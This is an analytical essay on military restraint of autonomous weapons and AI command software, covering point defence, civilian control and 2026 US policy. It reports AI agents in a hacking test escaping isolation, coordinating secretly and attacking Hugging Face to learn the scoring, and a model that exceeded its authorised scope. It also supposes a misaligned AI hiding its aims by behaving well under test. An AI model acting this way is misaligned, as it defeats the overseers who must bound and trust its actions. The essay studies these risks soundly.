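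How much OpenAI's limits restrain the military depends on definitions. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* notes that there is no agreed definition of an autonomous weapon, and that OpenAI's agreement mentions Directive 3000.09. If the contract uses the directive's definition, software that proposes five hundred targets for officers to approve is not an autonomous weapon. The ban on high-stakes automated decisions might cover it, but the Pentagon could reply that the officers' approval makes each decision a human one. When OpenAI published the agreement, it said that the contract refers to the January 2023 version of the directive and that later changes to the policy would not weaken the contract's terms.

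### Whether a supplier's refusal restrains the military

One firm's refusal rarely stops a military that can buy from others. If five companies could supply a suitable model and each independently had an 80 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that all five would refuse is only 33 per cent. In practice, companies watch one another, and one that sees a rival lose government business may become more willing to sell. The Pentagon also has alternatives if every company refuses. NSPM-11 directs agencies to buy from multiple vendors and lets them adapt open-source models or develop their own. No supplier can withdraw a model that the government already holds and runs itself.

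Refusal delays the military without changing what it wants. It has more effect when one company's model is far better than the rest or when staffs already depend on it. Replacing a model on classified networks means repeating security checks and retraining users. The one-year exceptions in NSPM-11 suggest that the White House expects some suppliers to be hard to replace.

A company's refusal may do more to help doubters inside the Pentagon. Anthropic knew its models better than any general did, and it risked valuable business by saying they were not ready for autonomous weapons. An official who has to approve such a weapon can cite that judgment, and would find it awkward to explain later why he ignored it. But this helps only if the weapon is reviewed, and the deputy secretary can waive the review.

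### AI agents that exceeded their orders

Brittle systems fail because they meet conditions they can't handle. In 2026, by contrast, some of the most advanced AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) were competent but did not stay within their orders.

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, according to OpenAI's technical report of August. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated independently and reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seem to have done so mainly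 to learn how the test was scored.

A military equivalent would be a unit that breaks into the umpires' office during an exercise. The agents were pursuing something related to their task by means their developer had not allowed, and more than half of them took part. This resembles identical drones failing together, except that the agents could also communicate. OpenAI also took a week to trace a finished attack to its own systems, which would be a very long time in a war.

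The incident has little bearing on most weapons that armies use now. The agents were taking a hacking test, so they already had the skills and the encouragement to break into computers. Software that recognises tanks from a drone cannot plan a break-in or recruit other drones. The incident is more relevant to software that helps run a campaign. In June, according to NDTV, the Pentagon announced that it was building "an interoperable network of AI agents" for commanders, with human judgment at the centre of every targeting decision. Military networks may restrict such agents more tightly than OpenAI's test did, but OpenAI had also meant to isolate its agents. The senior review would not catch the problem either, because Directive 3000.09 excludes cyber capabilities and systems that are not weapons.

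In September OpenAI shelved the public release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model, planned for October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope, according to Reuters, which cited the Wall Street Journal. This supports the sceptical reply, since a company in a commercial race held back a product because it might exceed its orders. But this was a public release, and by waiting OpenAI lost revenue and perhaps its lead over rivals. A general who expects to lose a city by waiting may deploy a system with the same test results.

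### When the systems pass their tests

Distrust of unreliable machines restrains a military only until the machines improve. The special operators in Somalia who had disconnected Maven found uses for it once it worked better. Horowitz is confident that the military will put reliability first, which implies that it will field autonomous weapons once it considers them reliable.

Machines do not even have to become as accurate as people. Say that a wrongful attack costs a commander 100 points, that attacks with human approval go wrong 1 per cent of the time, and that a machine acting alone goes wrong 3 per cent of the time. The machine's extra errors cost two points per attack on average. If waiting for human approval costs one point in missed targets and lost troops, he should keep the human. If engineers halve the machine's error rate to 1.5 per cent, its extra errors cost only half a point,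 and he should delegate, although the machine is still worse than his officers. He should also delegate to the original machine if the enemy speeds up and waiting starts to cost three points. (The numbers are invented, and real commanders do not keep score like this.)

Good test results are least reassuring for the catastrophe scenarios, because a misaligned AI that recognised a test would have good reason to behave as its testers hoped. Its record would then look the same as a trustworthy system's. Officers who had refused to delegate to unreliable machines might therefore give this one authority.

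## Why point defence is already automated

Armed forces long ago let machines decide when to fire in point defence, the short-range defence of a ship, vehicle or base against incoming missiles, shells or drones. At least 89 countries own automatic air-defence systems, according to *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a 2017 survey by the Stockholm research institute SIPRI. That count includes bigger systems such as Patriot, and the weapons in it generally also have a mode in which a person approves each launch. Even so, sceptics cannot simply reply that militaries will not let a machine decide to fire. They have to argue that point defence is a special case, and whether they are right depends on how these weapons work.

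### What a Phalanx crew sets and what the gun does

Anti-ship missiles sank the Israeli destroyer Eilat in 1967, and navies wanted a last defence against missiles that got past everything else. In 1980 the US Navy first installed Phalanx, the gun that the crew of the Stark left on standby. NavWeaps' *Description for Phalanx* points out that Phalanx, unlike many similar weapons, combines its radars, computer and gun in a single mounting. The US Navy calls it the only deployed close-in weapon that can do everything by itself, from searching for a target to checking whether the target was destroyed.

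Operators control the gun from a panel in the combat information centre or one near the mounting. *Close-In Weapon System Radar*, a reprinted Navy training text, describes two main modes. In manual mode, the computer identifies a threat and displays a recommendation to fire, and the operator fires the gun. In automatic mode, the computer selects the target, fires, and determines whether it has destroyed the target.

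The computer's criteria are simple. It checks whether an object is getting closer, whether its present path would hit the ship, and whether its speed falls between two limits that the crew can adjust. SIPRI notes that these guns rarely have the Identification Friend or Foe equipment that Patriot uses, so a friendly jet flying straight at the ship at a speed within those limits can meet all the criteria.

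An operator can stop the gun with a manual override, but has to notice a mistake first. Current versions fire about 75 rounds a second, so an operator who takes two seconds to react stops the gun after about 150 rounds. The captain's decision about when to switch on automatic mode matters more, because it can be made with some knowledge of which ships and aircraft are nearby.

### What Aegis can do and what the Navy allows

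Aegis, the combat system on American cruisers and destroyers, defends a much larger area with missiles. Its radar can track more than 100 targets, and the U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* describes it as a total weapon system "from detection to kill". Before a deployment, the crew write if-then rules called doctrine statements, based on the threats they expect in the region. A rule might tell the computer to treat as hostile anything that flies below 50 metres, approaches faster than 200 metres a second and gives no friendly reply. (These values are invented.)

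The crew also decide whether, when a track matches a rule, the computer only recommends an engagement or goes on to choose a weapon and launch it. SIPRI reports that crews reserve full automatic mode for self-defence against anti-ship cruise missiles. In normal practice the Navy requires a deliberate human step before any launch, backed by a switch that disables the launchers until somebody turns a key, whatever the rules in the computer.

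The use of the Aegis combat system is good evidence for sceptics who doubt that pressure for speed will push humans out of command. Rich Calabrese, who manages Aegis at its manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, told The War Zone that it could in theory always have operated fully autonomously (*Everything You Ever Wanted To Know About The Navy’s Ever-Evolving Aegis Combat System*). How much of that autonomy a crew uses depends on how far it trusts the system. American captains have therefore been able to delegate to Aegis for about four decades, and have mostly chosen not to, except against the threat that leaves them the least time to respond.

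Calabrese expects this to change. He said that engagements now happen so fast that "there's really no time for the operator to be in the loop", and that operators will increasingly have to supervise and veto. He works for a company that sells the automation, but engagement times partly support his claim.

### The seconds available

Radar waves travel in nearly straight lines, so the curve of the Earth hides a low-flying missile until it is fairly close. A radar can first detect the missile at about 4.12 × (√antenna height + √missile height) kilometres, with both heights in metres. For an antenna at 20 metres and a missile at 5 metres, that is 4.12 × (4.47 + 2.24), or about 28 kilometres.

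Suppose the captain wants to destroy the missile when it is 10 kilometres away. An interceptor that averages 800 metres a second needs 12.5 seconds to travel that far. Detection, identification and the captain's decision must fit into the remaining time.

| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 850 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| From radar horizon to ship | 92 seconds | 32 seconds |
| Left for detection, identification and decision, if the interceptor must meet it at 10 km | 46 seconds | 8 seconds |
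| From 1.5 km, where a gun might engage, to ship | 5 seconds | Under 2 seconds |

These are upper limits, since a radar may not pick out a small missile from the clutter of the waves as soon as it clears the horizon. The Navy training text gives the time between detection and engagement as less than a minute. Even doubling the antenna's height to 40 metres would give the crew only another 25 seconds against the slower missile and 9 against the faster one.

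A captain can approve an interceptor launch against one slow missile without much difficulty. Against one fast missile, the captain might have time to approve the launch, but hardly any to question the information behind it. Once a missile is within range of the gun, there is no time for anyone to usefully approve a shot. But the slower missile takes 87 seconds to get from the horizon to gun range, and the faster one takes about 31. An attentive crew can use that time to decide whether the gun should be on, and can switch it off if the object is a friendly helicopter.

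### Tanks and bases on land

Tanks face a more extreme version of the same problem. Trophy, an Israeli system that the US Army has also fitted to some of its tanks, detects an incoming rocket by radar, calculates whether it will hit and, if so, fires a burst of metal at it. A rocket fired from 100 metres away at 300 metres a second arrives in a third of a second. People need about a quarter of a second just to press a button when a light comes on. The crew can therefore choose only whether to turn Trophy on, and they must first consider any of their own infantry walking beside the tank.

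The US Army also put Phalanx on land, under the name Centurion C-RAM, to protect bases from rockets and mortars. SIPRI reports that the land version can engage only incoming projectiles, whereas the naval version can also fire at fast boats. It attributes the difference mainly to the greater risk of hitting the wrong thing on land. In Iraq, American operators generally had to confirm that a target was a rocket or mortar shell and that no friendly aircraft was in the way. They had time to check because a mortar shell can spend twenty seconds or more in the air.

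Militaries can also return some control of an automated weapon to people. The Army took a gun that could fire by itself at sea and gave an operator a say in when it fires, because the surroundings were more crowded and the threat allowed it.

### The accidents that navies accepted

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, Iraq fired an anti-ship missile at a group of ships that included the battleship USS Missouri. The Missouri released chaff, clouds of metal strips that confuse a missile's radar. The frigate USS Jarrett, two or three miles away, had a Phalanx in automatic mode, which fired at the chaff and hit the Missouri with four rounds. Nobody was seriously hurt. The British destroyer HMS Gloucester shot down the missile.

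In June 1996 an American A-6 attack aircraft was towing a target for the Japanese destroyer Yugiri during an exercise in the Pacific. The ship's Phalanx gun locked on to the aircraft and shot it down. Both crew members ejected and survived. The investigation found that a Japanese officer had given the order to fire before the A-6 was clear of the gun's engagement zone. The gun could not tell a tow plane from a target, so it was the officer's job to wait until the plane was clear. National Security Journal presents the shootdown as a warning about fully automated weapons, although the officer's early order also contributed to it.

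In a worse but lesser-known accident in 1989, a Phalanx on USS El Paso hit a target drone during an exercise, then fired again as the drone fell towards the sea. Some rounds struck the bridge of another American ship, USS Iwo Jima, and killed an officer.

None of these accidents ended the practice, most obviously because they killed one person in total, while the missiles that hit the Stark with its gun on standby killed 37. Investigators could also trace each accident to a problem a navy could fix without changing the gun, such as how ships were positioned or when an officer may order the gun to fire. And the navies that had the accidents would have been restricting their own weapon, whereas after the Patriot shootdowns the Air Force restricted one that belonged to the Army.

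Nobody knows whether Phalanx would have stopped the missiles that hit the Stark, so that comparison slightly overstates the case for the gun. Apparently no American ship shot down a missile in combat with a Phalanx until January 2024, when USS Gravely destroyed a Houthi cruise missile about a mile away. At a typical subsonic speed, the missile would have hit the ship about five seconds later. The US Navy had therefore kept an automatic gun for more than forty years even though it had hit friendly ships and had not saved one in combat. Navies treated it as insurance, because a military will tolerate a poor record when the alternative is to have no defence left against an incoming missile.

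### Whether the same conditions hold for command

Even critics of autonomous weapons have mostly accepted point defence. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, notes that Phalanx and its Dutch counterpart, Goalkeeper, raised far fewer legal and ethical concerns than later weapons. In 2020 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a treaty on autonomous weapons, gave as its reasons that such weapons work within tight limits in fairly controlled surroundings, attack munitions rather than people, and let a person override them (quoted in *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air-defence systems). The other usual arguments are that these weapons are defensive and that there is no time for a human decision.

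Commanders rarely face this lack of time, since most of a campaign's targets will still be there in an hour. Some, such as mobile rocket launchers, may drive away in ten minutes, but that still gives an officer time to look at a picture.

The small area matters because it limits the damage a mistake can do. In a 2016 report for the Center for a New American Security, *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Paul Scharre measures the danger of an autonomous weapon by the damage it could do before somebody corrects it. That depends on its firepower, its reach and how long a correction takes. He compares two weapons that home in on radars. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that a person has chosen, while the Israeli Harpy can search a wide area for over two and a half hours. The same sensor fault would be more dangerous in the Harpy, which has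 more chances to find a wrong target.

A malfunctioning Phalanx can do only limited damage, because it can hit things only within a few kilometres and empties its magazine of about 1,550 rounds in some 20 seconds. Software that directs a campaign has the ammunition of a whole air force and the reach of its aircraft, and it could take weeks for anyone to notice a fault in how it chooses targets.

The rule that the machine attacks objects and not people excludes very little. Phalanx can fire at aircraft, helicopters and small boats, all of which may have people in them. *Meaning-less Human Control* mentions a Russian naval gun, the AK-630M-2, whose exporter advertises it for use against "enemy manpower" on shore. A campaign's target list also consists largely of objects, such as depots, bridges and headquarters, so software that chose every target in a war could obey the rule. The school in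 Minab was on such a list as a military facility.

A defensive purpose restricts a machine more, as long as "defensive" means that it fires only at something already on its way. The enemy then determines when shooting starts. But the word can also be used for attacks on things that have not yet fired. Calabrese's description of how Aegis matches weapons to targets includes the option to "shoot the archer", meaning to destroy the launching aircraft or ship before it can fire. A general could likewise call most of a bombing campaign defensive because it destroys things that would otherwise attack his troops. Scharre adds that an armed autonomous drone on patrol in a crisis could in effect decide to start hostilities, which a gun that waits for a missile cannot do.

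The last condition is that a person switches the machine on. Any system can satisfy this, including one that runs an entire war, because somebody has to start it. The condition's value depends on how well that person can foresee what the system will do. A captain can roughly predict what Phalanx will do from its few criteria, but a general could not do the same with software that weighs thousands of considerations to rank his targets. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the American advocacy group ARI, argues that designers largely determine, before a system enters service, how well people can oversee it, so an operator cannot make up for an opaque design by being careful.

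In the Army AL&T interview *Critical Thinking with Paul Scharre*, Scharre disputed the claim that Aegis means militaries already have autonomous weapons. For the cases to be comparable, he said, the crew would have to set the ship to full automatic, point it at enemy territory and get off. His analogy is about offensive robots, but it also applies to command software. An Aegis crew can turn the system off within seconds and will die if it fails, so they have the means and the motive to watch it closely. Staff at a headquarters far from the front have much less motive to do so.

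Two of the five conditions, the lack of time and the small area, therefore distinguish a ship's gun from a campaign fairly clearly. The others are easier to stretch to cover other systems, which gives some force to the main worry in *Meaning-less Human Control*, that decades of practice with air defence have quietly set a low standard for human control in general. In 2014, for example, a British defence minister told Parliament that a human has to authorise weapons release even with Phalanx. For that to be true in automatic mode, switching the gun on must count as authorising every burst it later fires. This is a reasonable way to talk about a gun with 20 seconds of ammunition, but once officials are used to it, they could say the same of a system with no such limit.

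### The exemption for local defence

American policy makes several of these conditions formal requirements. Directive 3000.09 exempts a local-defence weapon from senior review only if it is supervised, targets only equipment and is meant to intercept "time-critical or saturation attacks". The weapon must also defend either a fixed installation with people in it or a vehicle, ship or aircraft with people on board. The exemption covers Phalanx, Trophy when supervised, and the automatic mode of Aegis when used in self-defence. It does not cover weapons that go out to look for targets or weapons meant to select people as targets.

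An exempt weapon still needs ordinary testing and a legal review. The directive also calls for officials to document why the exemption applies, before development and again before fielding. Commanders may not use or modify the weapon in ways the exemption doesn't cover unless they get the senior approval that was originally waived.

The exemption has grown since the first version of the directive in 2012, which covered the static defence of "manned" installations and the onboard defence of "manned" platforms. In an annotated copy of the 2023 revision, Scharre (2023) stressed that the central phrase about appropriate levels of human judgment had not changed. But the revision added networked defence, in which the weapon does not have to be at the base it protects, so local defence is less tied to a small area. A separate exemption, the one behind the armed robot dog example, covers weapons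 that defend uncrewed vehicles, whose loss would not kill anyone. It does not mention time-critical or saturation attacks, so it drops the condition that had justified automation.

### Drones and the growth of the exception

Drones are now the main reason to automate more defences, mostly because of their numbers rather than their speed. A propeller-driven attack drone flies at around 50 metres a second, so a base that detects one at 5 kilometres has 100 seconds to respond, more than a ship gets against a subsonic missile. But if 50 drones arrive together, one operator has two seconds for each, and a gun crew that approves every shot will lose. The base could add operators and guns, which wouldn't help against a single missile too fast for people to respond to, but automatic fire may be cheaper.

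Hegseth's September memorandum treats delay in approving counter-drone weapons as a risk. It gives officials 30 days to act on a request, and if they do not, the requester must tell the defense secretary's office, according to the department's announcement, which The St. Kitts Nevis Observer reprinted. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that a corrected version, dated 5 November, has officials record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction". Hegseth wrote, "Protection against the threat of drones will not be delayed by self-imposed restrictions".

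The memorandum does not let a machine fire without approval, because it does not change the rules on operational use. Its deadlines apply to offices that handle paperwork, radio frequencies and safety reviews. In January, the Pentagon's counter-drone task force had already given people more authority by expanding base commanders' power to detect, assess and respond to drones, ExecutiveGov reports. Still, a base that receives more weapons but no more soldiers to operate them will have a stronger reason to use any automatic mode the weapons have.

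Some defences can already fire at drones without individual approval. The Navy lists uncrewed aircraft among the targets of the current Phalanx, which still has its automatic mode. In 2025 United24, the Ukrainian government's fundraising platform, promoted a machine-gun turret called Sky Sentinel that it said could find, track and shoot down drones with almost no human involvement. United24 was seeking donors for the system, and its claim does not show that crews let the turret fire without approval. Ukraine has reason to want such a weapon, since Russia has sent hundreds of attack drones in a single night.

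Bases inside the United States are a harder case, because civilian aircraft fly nearby and stray rounds can land on private property. A single slow drone over such a base is not a saturation attack, and it is hardly time-critical if the base has a minute or more to respond. On a plain reading of the directive, a weapon intended to shoot at that drone automatically would need the senior review, but one intended for swarms would be exempt, although it could be the same gun with the same software. Once the base has the exempt weapon, compliance with the rule against using it outside the exemption depends on a commander who has just been told to weigh the risk of delay.

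## Civilian control over escalation

Hegseth, a civilian leader, pushed officers towards faster decisions in his memorandum on drones. The sceptical reply relies on the assumption that political leaders will also hold the armed forces back, because they want to decide for themselves whether a war spreads. A leader may be glad to let a gun shoot down drones by itself and still insist on choosing whether to bomb another country. Decisions that fall between these two are the difficult ones, because his forces can widen a war before he knows what they are doing.

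### Delegation, monitoring and punishment

In *Armed Servants* (2003), the political scientist Peter Feaver explains civilian control using principal-agent theory from economics. A principal hires an agent to do a job, but the agent knows more about the work and may want something different from it. In a democracy, elected leaders are the principals and military officers are their agents. Leaders delegate a task, monitor how officers carry it out, and punish them if they depart from what the leaders wanted. Feaver calls such departures shirking, even when the officers work hard. A general who fights a bigger war than the president asked for is shirking. Feaver holds that civilians have a right to be wrong, even if the general understands war better than the president does.

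In this account, an officer obeys when the expected penalty for shirking is greater than the gain. Suppose that a general would gain 10 points by ignoring an order and lose 50 if dismissed. If the president has a 60 per cent chance of finding out and would then dismiss him half the time, the expected penalty is 15 points, and the general obeys. If operations speed up until the president has only a 30 per cent chance of finding out, the expected penalty falls to 7.5 points, and the general ignores the order.

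Feaver points out that rules of engagement work partly as a reporting system. A commander who wants to go beyond them has to request permission, and his superiors learn from the request that the situation has changed. An autonomous system with broad permission to fire would not need to make such requests, so superiors would lose this source of information.

Speed makes it harder for leaders to correct what their forces do. In a hypothetical case, a president hears of a strike after 30 minutes, spends an hour with his advisers and needs another 15 minutes to get a new order to his forces. At the average pace reported for the first day of the Iran war, one attack every 86 seconds, those forces would carry out 73 more attacks before the order arrived. The president can still change the course of the campaign, but he can't change an engagement that a machine begins and ends in ten seconds, or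 recall a swarm that has lost its radio link. He has to give all his instructions for those in advance.

Leaders who distrust their officers might prefer a machine to a general, because it would not seek promotion or a bigger budget and, with a working communications link, might stop sooner than a scattered army would. But they would be relying on the software to pursue the aims they gave it. If the system were misaligned and had other aims, they would find it hard to notice in time, and they could not deter it by threatening dismissal.

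### How the Navy would run the quarantine

In October 1962 American spy planes photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in Cuba. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed services, wanted to bomb the sites and prepare an invasion. President John F. Kennedy chose a naval blockade, which he called a quarantine because a blockade is an act of war. He wanted to give the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, time to back down.

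Around the time the quarantine began, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara went to the Navy's command centre and asked Admiral George Anderson, the head of the Navy, exactly what would happen when a Soviet ship reached the line. He asked whether someone on the American ship would speak Russian and what the captain would do if the Soviet crew refused to stop. In the best-known version, which Graham Allison retells in *Essence of Decision* (1971), Anderson held up the Navy's manual and said it was all in there, then suggested that McNamara go back to his office and let the Navy run the blockade. The wording comes from later recollections, and Anderson disputed that the exchange was so heated.

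Both men had a reasonable case. The Navy had long experience of blockades, and a civilian who interferes with ships at sea can get sailors killed. But McNamara saw the quarantine as a message to Khrushchev, and a captain who followed standard procedure and fired on a freighter could ruin it. In Feaver's terms, McNamara was monitoring an agent who thought the job had already been delegated. Kennedy did not reappoint Anderson the following year and made him ambassador to Portugal, though the quarantine dispute may not have been the only reason, since Anderson had also fought McNamara over the choice of a new fighter aircraft.

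Kennedy kept adjusting the operation once it was under way. On the morning of 24 October, when he heard that some Soviet ships had stopped or turned back, he told the Navy to hold off and give them the chance to turn around. Michael Dobbs shows in *One Minute to Midnight* (2008) that the freighters carrying missiles had turned around more than a day earlier and were hundreds of miles away. Kennedy's information was out of date, but this did little harm because ships are slow. The next day he let the Soviet tanker Bucharest through after it identified itself, because it was unlikely to be carrying weapons and he didn't want to force a confrontation over oil. A system with orders to stop and board every Soviet ship at the line would have boarded it.

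### The retaliation Kennedy postponed

Kennedy and his advisers had already agreed on a nearly automatic response on 23 October. If an anti-aircraft missile in Cuba brought down a U-2, the high-altitude plane that photographed the missile sites, American aircraft would attack the battery most likely to have fired. Kennedy kept the final decision for himself, or for McNamara if nobody could reach the president and the evidence was clear.

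On 27 October a Soviet missile shot down a U-2 over eastern Cuba and killed its pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. The news reached Kennedy's advisers several hours later, and the military pressed him to carry out the plan. Dino Brugioni, a CIA photo analyst who later wrote a history of the crisis, recounts that the White House had to tell the Air Force not to launch without a direct order from the president.

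Kennedy decided to wait at least until the next day. That evening his brother Robert met the Soviet ambassador, offered a public pledge not to invade Cuba, and privately assured him that American missiles would leave Turkey. Khrushchev announced the next morning, less than 24 hours after the shootdown, that he would withdraw his missiles.

A pre-set system would have applied the plan of 23 October as soon as it confirmed the loss. Aircraft would have bombed the battery and killed Soviet soldiers, probably before Robert Kennedy reached the ambassador. The system would also have retaliated for a shot that Khrushchev had not ordered. Two Soviet generals in Cuba had authorised it after failing to reach their commander, and Moscow told them afterwards that they had been too hasty. President Kennedy did not know this, but by waiting he allowed for the possibility that Khrushchev had not given the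 order.

War might not have followed, because Khrushchev was already looking for a way out and could have accepted the loss of a battery as Kennedy accepted the loss of a pilot. But the risk was greater than the American planners knew, because the Soviet force in Cuba had nuclear warheads for its short-range weapons. A careful programmer could have added exceptions to the plan, but would have needed to foresee on 23 October that generals acting alone might fire the shot a few hours before a deal.

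The case supports the sceptics on the decision to escalate, but less strongly on fast combat. The Soviet battery fired at one aircraft and stopped, which gave Kennedy an evening to think. If missiles had kept bringing down American planes every few minutes, he would have had to choose much sooner between retaliating and calling off the flights.

### What Washington did not control

Kennedy worried, with good reason, about an early clash with a Soviet submarine. The Navy planned to force submarines to the surface with practice depth charges, small explosives meant as a signal. McNamara described the procedure to Kennedy on 24 October, and Washington sent a description to Moscow, but the submarine crews apparently never received it.

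On 27 October American destroyers surrounded the submarine B-59 and dropped these charges. The crew had been out of contact with Moscow, and the heat on board was extreme. According to Vadim Orlov, an officer on the submarine, its captain thought that war might have started and ordered the crew to ready a nuclear torpedo. Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer who was also aboard, helped calm him, and the submarine surfaced. Other Soviet veterans doubt that the captain came so close to firing. American leaders did not know at the time that the submarine had a nuclear torpedo.

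When US destroyers dropped depth charges to signal Soviet submarines during the Cuban missile crisis, political control failed even though people made every decision. The president had heard the plan, his defense secretary had supervised the Navy more closely than it liked, and the destroyer captains were broadly doing what their superiors had approved. A machine that followed the procedure perfectly would have dropped the same charges, because the procedure itself wrongly assumed that the submarine crews would understand the signal.

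On the same day, another U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace near Alaska on a routine mission that nobody had thought to cancel. Kennedy could follow a few operations closely, but his armed forces were carrying out hundreds. Political leaders who keep people in the loop to control escalation also rely on officers they have never met to notice when something is wrong.

### Johnson's targets in Vietnam

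President Lyndon Johnson tried to control a much longer campaign in the same way. From March 1965 to the autumn of 1968, American aircraft bombed North Vietnam in Operation Rolling Thunder. Johnson and a few advisers approved many of the targets themselves, often at a Tuesday lunch that no military officer regularly attended at first. They also drew zones around Hanoi, Haiphong and the Chinese border where pilots needed special permission to attack.

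Johnson feared, with good reason, a repeat of 1950, when China entered the Korean War as American troops approached its border. China sent some 320,000 troops to North Vietnam between 1965 and 1968, mainly engineers and anti-aircraft crews, though not all at once. Bombs that hit a Chinese railway town or a Soviet ship could have started a much larger war.

The restrictions put American pilots in danger and gave North Vietnam time to prepare. In the spring of 1965 American reconnaissance found North Vietnam building its first sites for Soviet anti-aircraft missiles. Washington refused to let the Air Force bomb them during construction, partly because Soviet technicians might be there. In July one of the missiles shot down an American fighter. The Joint Chiefs also wanted to destroy North Vietnam's main oil stores early in the campaign. By the time Johnson allowed attacks on the largest of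 them, in June 1966, the North Vietnamese had spread much of their fuel around the country in drums.

Admiral Ulysses S. Grant Sharp, who had overall command of the bombing, argued in *Strategy for Defeat* (1978) that this gradual approach had lost a war that air power could have won. Many officers agreed. In their view, each pause and restriction signalled that Washington lacked resolve and gave the enemy time to repair damage and build better defences.

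The historian Mark Clodfelter replies in *The Limits of Air Power* (1989) that heavier bombing would probably have failed too, because the communist forces in the South needed so few supplies from outside. He estimates that they needed about 34 tons a day in 1967, which fourteen trucks could carry. President Richard Nixon bombed with fewer restrictions and to greater effect in 1972, and Sharp's defenders can cite this as evidence. But by then North Vietnam was fighting with tanks and artillery that used far more fuel and ammunition, and Nixon had improved relations with China and the Soviet Union enough to run the risk. The military's complaint is convincing about the missile sites and the oil, but much less convincing about the outcome of the war.

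Officers also evaded close control during Rolling Thunder. In June 1967 American pilots strafed the Soviet merchant ship Turkestan in a North Vietnamese port, and Colonel Jack Broughton destroyed their gun-camera film to protect them. Washington found out after the Soviet Union complained. A court-martial fined Broughton, though the Air Force later set the verdict aside. Software controlling the guns could have blocked them from firing near the port, and it would not have destroyed evidence to protect the pilots. Machines may well follow fixed limits more reliably than people do. But Johnson kept changing his limits, tightening them when he hoped for talks and loosening them when he lost patience. Somebody would have had to turn each change into instructions for the software and check that it applied them as he intended.

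His method would also be far too slow for 2026. If the Tuesday lunch approved 20 targets a week, a list of 1,000 would take 50 weeks. A president today can set the aims and forbid some kinds of target, but he cannot review the list. Political control over the choice of targets therefore weakened long before anyone proposed giving that choice to AI, and many American officers think this was good.

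Leaders can take back some control over escalation after a disaster. In February 1991 American bombs hit a shelter in Baghdad and killed more than 400 civilians. Commanders then sharply reduced the bombing of the city, and General Colin Powell, the president's chief military adviser, reviewed proposed targets there. They could do this in a few days because the air campaign did not depend on hitting Baghdad that week.

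### Civilian leaders who want more autonomy

Feaver's account predicts that officers who expect monitoring and punishment will do what their civilian leaders want, but not that those leaders will want restraint. If a president wants more autonomous weapons, a general who deliberately delays them would be shirking under this account.

NSPM-11, the memorandum the White House issued in June, leans towards speed. It replaces a Biden administration memorandum, and Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift from governing AI cautiously to adopting it quickly. The order to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days does not specify whether the new version should loosen the rules on human judgment. The update must ensure the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command. Crowell & Moring thought the result could radically change American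 policy on AI in war, which is possible, but the order itself does not go that far.

Some of the memorandum's definitions would help a sceptic. It defines the chain of command as a succession of "individuals", so a program cannot hold a place in it. AI systems must be controllable, which means someone can monitor what they do and correct it. In Feaver's terms, the White House wants an agent it can watch and correct. But the definition sets no time limit, so a correction made after an attack could satisfy it.

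CSIS also finds support in the memorandum for holding people accountable at every level of command, but the passage on accountability is narrower than that. It holds commanders accountable for obligations on free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and privacy, and does not mention wrongful strikes. The White House also ordered a classified annex within the same 90 days, so the public may not see all the rules even if the Pentagon publishes a new directive.

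Hegseth is meanwhile building an organisation to spread autonomous weapons. In April he told Congress that the Pentagon would soon announce a "sub-unified command" for autonomous warfare, a headquarters that would sit beneath an existing one. By 30 September, when he announced the plan in a speech at the Marine base at Quantico, it had become a full four-star command with some of the powers of a military service. Vincent obtained the memorandum of 30 November that sets the timetable for Autonomous Warfare Command:

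| Date | Planned step |
|---|---|
| 4 December 2026 | Send guidance to the forces and direct the services on career fields for robotics |
| 31 December 2026 | Consult Congress on the command's powers, including over purchasing |
| 7 January 2027 | Send President Trump the Pentagon's choice of commander |
| 1 October 2027 | Reach initial operational capability |

The two men running the project, a former energy trader who had served in the Marines and a Navy SEAL senior chief, report directly to Hegseth. A defense secretary who finds the services slow can bypass them by giving the work to a new agent he has picked himself. The command's approved mission is to build and sustain large numbers of cheap unmanned systems and to work with industry on them. The mission does not include authority to let machines choose targets. But the robotics career fields will give junior officers, too, a stake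 in these weapons, which makes them less likely to warn a president against using them later.

Creating a command of this kind requires a law. If Congress does not pass one, Hegseth can delegate the authorities he already has, according to the November memorandum.

### The defence bill for fiscal 2027

American officers answer to both the president and Congress, who do not always agree. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes a year of public disagreement between Congress and the Pentagon. The NDAA, or National Defense Authorization Act, is the yearly law that sets defence policy.

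In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft with the most detailed American rules so far on human control of autonomous weapons. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft would put the directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and require that commanders and operators be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". The systems would have to let operators supervise them and intervene or end an attack, include a fail-safe for manual control, and keep records of the data and logic behind their choice of targets. A separate clause would forbid autonomous systems and AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon.

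These rules fit Feaver's account well. Supervision and intervention let people correct a system while it acts, and the records would let Congress find out afterwards what it did. The military could hardly keep claiming that it cannot know whether it used AI in a particular strike. Much would depend on how the Pentagon interpreted the rule on intervention. No operator can stop a drone that has lost its radio link, but its maker might argue that a timer that ends the mission after twenty minutes is a method of termination.

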